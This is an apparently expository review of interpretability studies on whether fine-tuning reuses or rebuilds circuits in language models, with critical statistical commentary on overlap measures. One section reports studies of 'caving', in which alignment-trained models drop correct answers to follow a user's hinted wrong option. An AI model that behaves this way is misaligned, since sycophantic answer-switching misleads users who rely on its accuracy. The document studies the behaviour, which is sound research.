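The first idea also gives a simple measurement for a finished update, which is how much of ΔW can be reproduced by rescaling the old pieces. One value matrix of the small Pile model has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, and the decomposition uses 226 pieces for it. Rescaling those pieces would reproduce, on average, 226/589,824 of a random update's squared size, or about 0.04%. A much larger share for a fine-tuning update would suggest that training had adjusted existing pieces. It wouldn't show that the new behaviour depends on them, because the behaviour could come from the rest of the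 update.

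## Does fine-tuning keep the circuit the original model used?

Researchers can find the circuit that the base model uses for a task, then check whether the fine-tuned model still uses it. An influential 2024 study concluded that it does, and that fine-tuning makes the old circuit work better. Later studies report more change, but several of their measures can show a large change even when the computation stays the same.

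### A circuit for finding what is in a box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things a text mentions. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. Because the list names each object before its box, the model can't answer by finding "Box F" earlier in the text and repeating what followed it.

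Prakash and colleagues compared the base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, did about as well. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning, and both reached 82%. The study set out to explain why training on arithmetic had improved the model at a seemingly unrelated task.

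The team used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B. Path patching is a finer version of activation patching that replaces only the signal passing from one component to another. The replacement comes from a prompt whose boxes, objects and question are different. If the probability of the right answer changes from p to p′, the path's score is (p′ − p)/p, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives −0.25. The team first looked for attention heads with a strong direct effect on the output, then for heads that strongly affect those, and kept working backwards in this way. They found 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1%. This left 72, a few of which are counted more than once because they act at several token positions.

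The heads form four groups that pass information along a chain:

- Five structure readers act where the box label first appears (the "F" in "The apple is in Box F") and collect information about that statement.
- Twenty position detectors act on the label in the question and find where in the list the right object stands.
- Seven position transmitters bring this position to the last token.
- Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

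The evidence that the model tracks positions comes from patching. The team copied the position heads' activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object into one whose answer was the first. This pushed the model towards naming the third object in the new list. The structure readers' role is less certain. No such test revealed what they carry, and the team named them after the tokens they attend to.

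Prakash and colleagues then ran each fine-tuned model with only these 72 heads active, replacing every other head's output with its average. They kept all the feed-forward layers active.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Accuracy with random heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
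| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The original circuit is still present after fine-tuning. In both arithmetic models, it does better on the task than the whole of Llama-7B, so its attention heads, or the feed-forward layers around them, must have improved.

The faithfulness scores for these two models look higher than they should, though. Even if fine-tuning had not improved the old circuit at all, the circuit would still score 0.66, which gives a faithfulness of 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. The observed values of 0.89 and 0.88 mean that the old heads account for 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points that arithmetic training added, and the rest requires heads outside the original circuit. The random circuits are also an easy control to beat. They score far below guessing, which suggests that switching off most heads at random breaks the model.

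### Patching from one model into another

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Goat-7B on a prompt, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and used them to replace the same heads' outputs while Llama-7B processed the same prompt.

Patching the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Patching in the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially, though less. The results were similar with FLoat-7B as the source. Llama's later layers could evidently use activations from the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning kept the form in which the model stores this information.

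The experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows that the improvement is present in the value fetchers' outputs, but not that it mainly arises there, as they conclude. The value fetchers are the last group in the chain, so in Goat-7B their outputs already benefit from anything that earlier heads or feed-forward layers do better. If fine-tuning had improved only the position detectors, Goat's value fetchers would receive better positions and copy the right object more often, and patching their outputs into Llama would still close the whole gap. The improvement from the position transmitters shows that some of the gain does arise earlier. Giving Llama only the *weights* of Goat's value fetchers would separate the two explanations, because the fetchers would then have to work with Llama's own position signals.

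Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, used a narrower patch. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task with John, Mary and the drink, whose circuit earlier research had mapped. They moved only the attention patterns, which determine the tokens a head attends to, from the fine-tuned model into the original. The original model still had to do the copying itself, and it became better at the task. Attention patterns also depend on earlier layers, but this result shows that part of the improvement came from attending to the right tokens.

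Their measurements of the circuit over 100 passes through the training data are among the clearest evidence of amplification. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in output scores, rose from about 3.5 to 11.6 after three passes and to 26.8 after 100. In the fine-tuned model, the original circuit's heads alone produced about 81% of the new circuit's effect after three passes and 98% after 100. New heads also took on old roles. One backup head became a regular contributor, and its direct effect on the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

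Some heads in this circuit make the right name less likely, and fine-tuning strengthened those too. This fits better with amplifying the whole existing mechanism than with rebuilding it for this one task, which might be expected to weaken those heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise describes post-training as tuning a cue-following mechanism that the model had from pretraining.

### Did the circuit grow?

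The 72 heads made up Llama-7B's circuit. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search on Goat-7B, they found 175 heads, arranged in the same four groups. They describe this circuit as approximately a superset of the original and conclude that fine-tuning added components.

| Group | Heads in Llama's circuit | Heads in Goat's circuit | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
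| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

Goat's circuit contains 75% of the heads in Llama's circuit but lacks a third of the value fetchers, so calling it a "superset" overstates the overlap. The overlap is also smaller by other measures. Only 31% of the heads in Goat's circuit are in Llama's, and the shared heads make up 28% of all the heads in either circuit (the Jaccard overlap).

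The growth from 72 to 175 heads is partly due to the experimenters' choices, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues kept 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B before pruning. For the structure readers, they started with 5 heads in Llama-7B and 40 in Goat-7B, and pruning removed none from Llama-7B and one from Goat-7B. If they had started with 40 in both, they might have found much less growth.

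Another of their results suggests that many of the "added" heads already helped with entity tracking in the base model, before any arithmetic training. Running the unmodified Llama-7B with only the heads in Goat's circuit gave an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this removed heads that work against the right answer. That could explain why the reduced model beats the full one, but not why it beats Llama with only its own 72 heads, which also scored 0.66 even though most of those harmful heads should be missing there too. Switching off the heads outside Goat's circuit recovers 11 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy that fine-tuning added.

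The study's ablations also show that the circuit doesn't account for all of the model's ability. Removing all 68 of Goat's value fetchers from the full model halved its accuracy, to 0.41, so other heads, perhaps backups, can evidently fetch the object too. Removing the 40 position detectors reduced accuracy to 0.06. The ability thus depends much more on finding the position than on the particular heads that use it.

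Fine-tuning doesn't always enlarge circuits either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied the same stopping rule before and after ordinary LoRA training, and the circuits afterwards were about half the size. In 23 of 32 cases, the effective number of connections carrying the circuit's importance fell.

### The same components, connected differently

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do. For example, GPT-2 gets about 98% of the sentences about John and Mary right without fine-tuning. A model that starts out bad at a task might have to change more.

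They therefore trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on five kinds of arithmetic problem. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, its accuracy rose from 18% to about 80%. At several points during training, they extracted a circuit made of nodes, which are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. They estimated each edge's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between two prompts by the gradient of the model's output error, averaged over five steps between the prompts. The top 5% of edges formed the circuit.

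Between consecutive checkpoints, the proportion of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the proportion of nodes that did. Changes became rarer as training went on. Edges also changed faster than nodes under full fine-tuning and three restricted methods (including LoRA and IA3), and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires the connections between existing components.

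That may be right, but much of the difference would appear anyway, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces nine of them, 90% of its edges have changed but the number of nodes has not. Small changes in score can also move edges across the 5% cut-off, and an edge that leaves and comes back counts as two changes. Extracting the circuit repeatedly from a single checkpoint, using different samples of prompts, would show how much of the turnover is noise.

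In the same study, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges, and 357 of its top 1,000, with the circuit for multiplication and division. Circuits for different tasks can therefore share many edges, perhaps because both tasks require reading numbers and producing an answer. A similar overlap between the circuits found before and after fine-tuning would not show that the model still solves the task in the same way.

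Changes in a circuit are also harder to interpret when the base model fails at the task. If 82% of the model's answers are wrong, a circuit that reproduces its behaviour mostly produces wrong answers. If that circuit changes during fine-tuning, the model may have replaced one way of solving the problem with another, or it may have had no working method to begin with.

The best evidence that the changed edges matter comes from using them to guide training. Wang and colleagues found the five layers with the most edge changes and repeated the fine-tuning with higher-rank LoRA updates in those layers. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the gain was only half a percentage point. Edge changes seem to mark layers where higher-rank updates help, at least for some tasks, but finding those layers required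 fine-tuning the model once first.

### Can a circuit found before training predict the one found afterwards?

Some fine-tuning methods train only the parts of the base model that matter most for a task, which depends on circuits staying the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that this is a poor way to choose what to train, because a mechanism found in the current weights doesn't reflect the changes that training will make.

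*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) ranked the parts of Mistral-7B by their effect on four simple language tasks, before and after full fine-tuning. It ranked weight matrices and single weights, which it calls "neurons", separately. Across the two rankings, only 18% to 26% of the top 50 parts after fine-tuning had been in the top 50 before.

They then tried to predict the later ranking. Their method first fine-tunes the model very slightly, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the normal learning rate, to find the direction in which training will move the weights. It then extrapolates. If E is a part's importance, θ the original weights and Δθ the small update, the estimate is

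E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ,

where S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights and K sets how far to extrapolate. Suppose a part's importance is 1, and it is increasing by 0.1 per step at the start and by 0.3 per step ten steps later. The average rate is 0.2, so the estimate is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The method averages the estimates for ten values of K.

The predicted top 50 matched the real top 50 better than the original ranking did in every case, but the overlap was only 28% to 36%.

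The rankings had a larger effect when Chen and colleagues used them to choose which 20% of the weights to train:

| How they chose the weights | Accuracy on logic (%) | Accuracy on arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| By importance before training | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| By predicted importance after training | 98.5 | 98.8 |

On logic problems, training the weights that mattered beforehand worked no better than training random ones. However, these comparisons may exaggerate the value of the prediction. Training *all* the weights reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, about what guessing among the seven answer options would give, so the training settings were probably unsuitable. The methods may differ partly in how well they work under those settings.

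The low overlap is also weaker evidence of a changed circuit than it may seem. Mistral-7B has more than 2,000 parts at the level of weight matrices, so two random lists of 50 would share less than 3% on average. An overlap of around 20% is well above chance. In Chen and colleagues' estimates, the top 10 parts account for nearly 90% of the total effect. The other 40 matter little, and small changes can reorder them, so a model could keep all of its most important parts and still have a low top-50 overlap. Weighting the overlap by effect would be more informative. It would also help to measure the overlap between two separate fine-tuning runs, since even these may not produce the same list.

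### Does reinforcement learning preserve more than supervised fine-tuning?

Models often forget less when fine-tuned with RL than with SFT. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* whether RL also keeps more of the original circuit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, first with SFT and then with a version of GRPO.

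To find each model's circuit, they learned a mask over its attention heads. They took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule or the order of the answer options. For a head with mask value m, they replaced its activation a on the first question with

(1 − m)a + ma′,

where a′ is its activation on the second. Training adjusted the masks so that the model gave the answer appropriate to the second question, with a penalty for using many heads. The heads whose masks ended near 1 formed the circuit.

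The starting model's circuit contained 297 of the 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52% of the original 297. After RL, it had about 296, including 68% of the original heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that SFT reorganises the circuit and RL preserves more of it.

#### What chance alone would give

To interpret these percentages, we need to know the overlap expected by chance. If the SFT circuit were 265 heads chosen at random from 576, it would include, on average, 46% of the original 297 heads. A random circuit of 296 heads would include 51%. The same calculation for Goat-7B, done group by group with Llama's 1,024 heads, gives about 5%.

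| Comparison | Original heads in the new circuit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B and Goat-7B | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen before and after SFT | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen before and after SFT and RL | 68% | 51% |

SFT kept only about 18 more of the original heads than a random selection would. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a standard test based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible overlap between random sets. By this test, the SFT overlap is about three standard deviations above chance and the RL overlap about eight. Both are unlikely to be coincidences, but the SFT overlap is still close in size to what two unrelated circuits would have. About 5 of the 16 percentage points between SFT and RL are due to the RL circuit being larger.

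Overlap is a weak measure for large circuits because they would share many heads even if the heads were chosen at random. Two circuits that each contain 5% of a model's heads would share about 5% of their members by chance, so an overlap of 50% is far more than chance would produce. If each circuit contains half the heads, chance alone would give an overlap of about 50%. If each contains 90%, they must share at least 89% of their members, however different their computations are. A mask that keeps half of all heads also does little to narrow down where the computation happens.

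#### Other reasons for caution

Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the RL model starting from an SFT model. If that was the SFT model in the comparison, then SFT had already dropped the extra heads from the circuit, and RL must have brought back a net total of nearly 50 rather than preserving them. They suggest that continued RL may restore parts of a circuit. Alternatively, the masks may vary from one extraction to the next, so that some heads drop out and return without any real change in the model.

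The study also examines the circuit for chemistry questions, the subject the model was learning, while the forgetting it is meant to explain affects other abilities, such as common sense and following instructions. A direct test would extract circuits for those abilities and compare them before and after training. The experiment covers a single model and leaves out the feed-forward layers.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found almost no correlation between how necessary a head had been to the starting model and how its mask changed (−0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after RL). If fine-tuning built on the heads that the starting model most depended on, one might expect those heads to become more prominent in the new circuits.

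### How much do circuits vary when the model stays the same?

The chance baseline is the overlap expected between unrelated circuits. Researchers also need to know how much two circuits extracted from the *same* model overlap, because fine-tuning can't be responsible for differences that appear without it.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran circuit discovery with 7,561 combinations of reasonable settings and obtained 3,218 different circuits. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.14, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of this size, yet the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. Small circuits can easily overlap more than chance would predict, so such an overlap doesn't show that two circuits are similar. If the circuits found in a base model and its fine-tuned version shared 10% of their edges, that could be far above chance and still not show whether fine-tuning had changed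 the circuit.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that a high overlap can be close to chance. Repeated extractions from the same RL-trained models had a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model, random selections from the available candidates already overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. The extractions' rankings of the parts agreed much better than chance, so comparing rankings may reveal a similarity that is missed by comparing only which parts were selected.

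Detecting a real difference between circuits may take several extractions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in five Pythia models, pairs of circuits extracted from similar inputs overlapped more on average than pairs from less similar inputs, but by only 0.013 to 0.032. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen pair from similar inputs had a higher overlap than a randomly chosen pair from less similar inputs in 65% to 85% of cases. If the effect of fine-tuning were this small, a study that extracted one circuit before training and one afterwards could easily get the direction wrong.

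### Learning speed as evidence of reuse

Researchers can also test for reuse without comparing circuits, by measuring how fast a network learns. If a network can reuse an old computation, it should learn a related task faster than a new network does. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 31 hours. Networks trained on this task represent each number as an angle and add the angles, so researchers know what the computation is.

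The experiment compared two implementations of this method. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in some of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer and left about 84 nearly unused. In the other version, the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, and the computation spread over almost the whole layer. They measured the spread with an effective number of neurons, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of a neuron's output weights. For example, four neurons with a values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective number of 2²/2 = 2. The concentrated networks had about 154 effective neurons and the distributed ones about 254.

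Sager and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on a new operation and counted the passes through the data, or epochs, until accuracy on unseen problems reached 90%:

| Starting point | Epochs to learn subtraction | Epochs to learn multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated addition network | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition network | 1,540 | 1,940 |
| New network | 1,410 | 1,200 |

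Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated network learned subtraction in less than half the time a new network needed, which looks like reuse. But the distributed network, which had learned the same method for addition, was no faster than a new network.

The unused neurons explain much of the difference. When the researchers deleted them from the concentrated network, its accuracy on addition stayed the same, but it took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 652 in the matching runs. This removed about two thirds of its advantage over the distributed network. Unused neurons can't explain all of the difference, because every neuron in a new network is free, and a new network still took 1,410 epochs. The fast learning seems to require both the trained part of the network and free neurons to add to it.

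Reuse was easier to see when the new task needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to every sum. Both kinds of network then learned 2.3 to 6.6 times as fast as a new one, and neither was consistently faster than the other. For multiplication, which doesn't use the same angles, their earlier training slowed both down. Learning speed can therefore reveal reuse, but fast learning may also come from spare capacity, and slow learning doesn't prove the useful computation is missing.

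The same experiments suggest that circuit comparisons can mislead. Sager and colleagues took a concentrated network that had already learned addition and kept training it on addition, but with the rescaled gradients. Within 300 epochs, the computation had spread over more than 95% of the layer by their measure, while accuracy on unseen problems stayed above 98%. Comparing the neurons in use before and after would have shown a large change, even though the network was still doing the same task and, as far as the researchers could tell from their checks on both kinds of network, using the same method.

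## Does fine-tuning build a behaviour or switch on one that was already there?

The TauGate experiment tested mode selection, the choosing and rescaling of existing computations, only on a small network already trained on rotated digits. Researchers have studied much larger changes in language models, such as learning to follow instructions or to reason at length. One way to show that training only switched a behaviour on is to produce it in the base model with a method that could hardly have taught it. Another is to restore the original weights of the components that carry the behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains.

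### Heads that make a model give in to a hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used both tests on a common fault they call caving. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." They tested four types of cue: a user's opinion, an invented earlier reply in which the model picked the wrong option, an off-topic fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that answered the same question incorrectly. Alignment-trained models caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

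To find the attention heads responsible, they took cases where a cue had changed a correct answer. They ran the model with the cue but reset the heads one at a time, returning each head's output at the last token to its value without the cue. Then they reset the eight heads that had each restored the most answers, all together. This undid 92% of the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had also been used to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread across more heads, and resetting sixteen undid only 58% of the changes.

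The four types of cue mostly rely on the same heads. Heads selected using three types and tested on the fourth still undid at least 81% of the changes in Llama and 60% in Gemma-2-9B.

#### Putting the old weights back

If alignment training had built caving into these heads, restoring their old weights should reduce it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this by copying the base model's query and output weights into six heads in each of two aligned models. These six are not the same set as the eight above. Three are "readers", which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and three are "writers", which attend mostly elsewhere but strongly affect the answer.

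Caving barely changed, going from 80% to 81–82% in a Tulu model (Llama-3.1-8B after SFT) and from 100% to 95–99% in Gemma-2-2B. Restoring the heads' key and value weights in Tulu also made no difference.

Copying in the other direction shows that weights outside the six heads do matter. Replacing the first twelve layers of the Llama base model with those of the SFT model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, even though all six heads are in later layers. Copying only the feed-forward weights of the first two layers raised it to 57%. But copying the twelve layers also raised the share of questions the model answered correctly without a cue, from 3% to 72%. The early layers may therefore carry a general ability to handle chat format, and caving may come with it.

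An analyst who examined ΔW only in the circuit's heads would miss the change that made the model cave, because that change affects the heads' inputs. The experiment shows that the aligned model caves just as much without the changes to the weights the team replaced. It doesn't show that ΔW is zero in these heads, or that no other head's weights contribute.

#### The base model already caves in plain text

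The prompt format explains much of why alignment seems to add caving, even if the base model already has the mechanism. Aligned models are designed for chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and most base models handle it badly. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue. Both kinds of model can handle plain text. The table shows how often a cue changed an answer that both versions of a model got right without the cue.

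| Model | Base, chat format | Aligned, chat format | Base, plain text | Aligned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In plain text, three of the first four models caved at least as often before alignment as after. Only OLMo caved more after alignment, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when the team scored the written answers instead of the model's probabilities for each letter. The chat-format results alone would suggest that alignment taught all four models to cave.

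#### Two hundred examples, or none

About 200 training examples were enough to make the Llama base model cave in chat format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained LoRA adapters on general assistant examples that contained no cues, and caving rose to between 86% and 94%, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples instead raised it to between 81% and 91%. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's aligned version of Llama undid 54% to 73% of the answer changes in the models trained on general examples, and 37% to 58% in those trained on code. However, the briefly trained models were worse at answering the questions. Without a cue, those trained on general examples answered about half correctly, compared with 73% for the SFT model.

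The base model also caved without fine-tuning, and placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised its caving from 22% to 69%. On 41 questions that the model could answer after the same text with or without chat roles, cues changed 46% of its answers with the roles and none without them. Resetting the six reader and writer heads undid about half of the changes that followed the chat turns, and almost all of this effect came from the writers.

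This is the most direct evidence that the behaviour was already available, because the weights stay the same and these eight turns give the model no example of caving to learn from in the prompt. Together with the fine-tuning result, it suggests that caving in chat format can be a side effect of making a model act as an assistant.

#### What the final stage of training adds

The team also compared models before and after a final stage of RL, using the DPO and RL versions of Tulu and OLMo. The effect of the cue, measured as the rise in the probability of the suggested option, grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, though only modestly, by at most 0.12. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model whose weights had barely changed during RL.

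To find out where this increase comes from, they ran the DPO model with the attention patterns that the RL model produced on the same prompt, and vice versa. They swapped the patterns in only six middle layers, just below the first reader head. If S is the effect of the cue, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

M = (S of the DPO model after the swap − S of the DPO model) / (S of the RL model − S of the DPO model).

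For example, if the cue adds 0.30 to the probability in the DPO model, 0.40 in the RL model and 0.37 in the DPO model after the swap, M is 0.7. For user opinions, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. The swap doesn't show that RL changed these six layers' weights, because attention also depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

One test the team set in advance failed in Tulu. The six layers were supposed to move more than twice as much of the difference as any random control set, but some of the random sets moved 63% to 74%. Those sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head. For each model, the team then drew 20 new sets without layer 17, and all of them moved less than 30%. Layer 17 plausibly explains the failure, but the team found this explanation after seeing the failure and tested it on the same questions. In all, they list thirteen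 rules set in advance that their results did not meet.

The circuit also matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. When models answered trivia questions in free text, resetting the circuit's heads undid 16% of the changes caused by the cue in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama. Resetting random heads in Llama undid almost as much. The study therefore explains how a model picks a suggested letter, which is only a small part of sycophancy.

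### Instructions as switches

Unlike caving, which is a side effect of training, following instructions is one of its main aims. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how this ability develops in the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2 in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave the models the same word with different instructions, such as to give an adjective's opposite or its comparative form.

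They first looked for where a model stores the instruction. They patched the residual stream from the instruction's last token into a run on the word alone, with a filler token in place of the instruction. This made the correct answer rank higher among the model's predictions, so the model evidently summarises the instruction before it processes the word. Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time could underestimate both.

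Base models build these summaries too. A simple classifier could identify the task from a summary more than 98% of the time, both before and after instruction tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning gives the summaries a new role, which is to select the circuit in the later layers that will process the word. On this account, training connects an existing representation to existing computations.

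The evidence for that role is weaker than that for the summaries. It comes from tracing which attention heads lie on influential paths through models with about one billion parameters, without intervening on those paths. The active heads looked similar across tasks in early layers and different in later ones. But the reported similarity scores (0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two) compare two settings of the tracing method, not two tasks, so the tracing may just be less stable in later layers. A more direct test would be to transfer a summary from the tuned model into the base model and check whether the later heads switch.

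### Turning up a direction that was already there

In Gupta and Gupta's study of conflicting passages, DPO training raised a small Qwen model's rate of following the passage from 0.59 to 0.96 on questions like those in the training data. About 90% of this gain came in the first fifth of the training steps. The direction that separates following the passage from following memory barely rotated, keeping a cosine of at least 0.968 with the original direction throughout training. We would expect this pattern if training amplified an existing direction.

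The effect of subtracting that direction is harder to interpret. In a model trained by SFT on conflicting passages, it lowered the rate of following the passage to 0.27, compared with 0.67 after subtracting a random direction. But the untouched starting model had a rate of 0.47, so the subtraction removed more than training had added. This shows reuse, because following the passage still depends on the old direction, but the improvement may have arisen elsewhere. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that training may have added computations along directions they did not measure.

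Their results for GRPO show why RL may be especially likely to reuse what a model already has. None of the five GRPO variants reliably made the model follow the passage more often, although training raised the rewarded score, from 0.44 to 0.56 in one case. On 61% of the training questions, all the answers in a group received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from comparing them.

### Does reasoning training teach skills or timing?

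Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Training may have taught them new skills, such as checking a result or backtracking from a mistake, or only when to use skills they already had. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by building a hybrid from a base model and its reasoning version.

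One experiment used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, then trained one steering vector per category for the base model. The base model generated the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model. This design relies on the base model for the reasoning skills and uses the reasoning model to determine when to apply them.

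Three reasoning models with the same 32-billion-parameter base allow a close comparison on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model and its training | Base model (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, RL only | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill, SFT on another model's reasoning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ, SFT and then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

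Across three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap for four RL models and 11% for four SFT models. In the RL pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, while SFT on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones.

The result for RL is good evidence of reuse, because a few fixed vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems. Replacing them with random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the "timing" includes a lot of help from the reasoning model, which runs at every token and shows exactly where the base model is about to write something different. The vectors were also trained with the reasoning model as the target. Choosing the category at random still closed 20% to 28% of the gap, so part of the benefit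 doesn't depend on using the right skill at the right moment.

The SFT result is weaker evidence that training adds skills. Venhoff and colleagues note that the hybrids may have failed because the base model lacked the skills, or because the method didn't find vectors that would trigger them. They also found that hybrids built on larger SFT models recovered more, and suggest that larger base models already have more of the skills in the training examples.

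#### Features before and after training

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with a different method. They trained one base model with SFT and with RL on the same mathematics data, then fitted a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one common list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vector has length 1 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model, the tuned model's share is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means the feature is almost unique to the tuned model. The models shared most features. SFT produced many features with a share above 0.8, whereas RL produced few.

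Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help RL models on tasks outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five tasks. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in another. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers. They interpret this as a sign that the base models already had the knowledge but did not normally activate it.

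The choice of questions makes both effects look larger. The base model starts at 0% on these questions and the RL model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the first score and lower the second. For example, a base model pushed into guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. A fair comparison would force the same number of randomly chosen features to the same values.

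Two other studies suggest that RL mostly changes what a model writes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that RL strengthens features for format and weakens features for content. In one model, RL also suppressed features that respond to derailed text, such as stray characters and endless blank lines. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed the final distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

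### The case for new abilities

The opposing view is that some training gives a model abilities it lacked. Much of this debate uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. RL that raises its success rate to 50% makes it far more useful but only raises pass@256 from 92% to nearly 100%, because the base model could already find the solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work in which standard RL often raised pass@1 but left pass@k for large k unchanged, or even lowered it. A likely reason is that RL has no success to reinforce when the model never produces a correct answer to a problem, which also limited GRPO in the work on conflicting passages.

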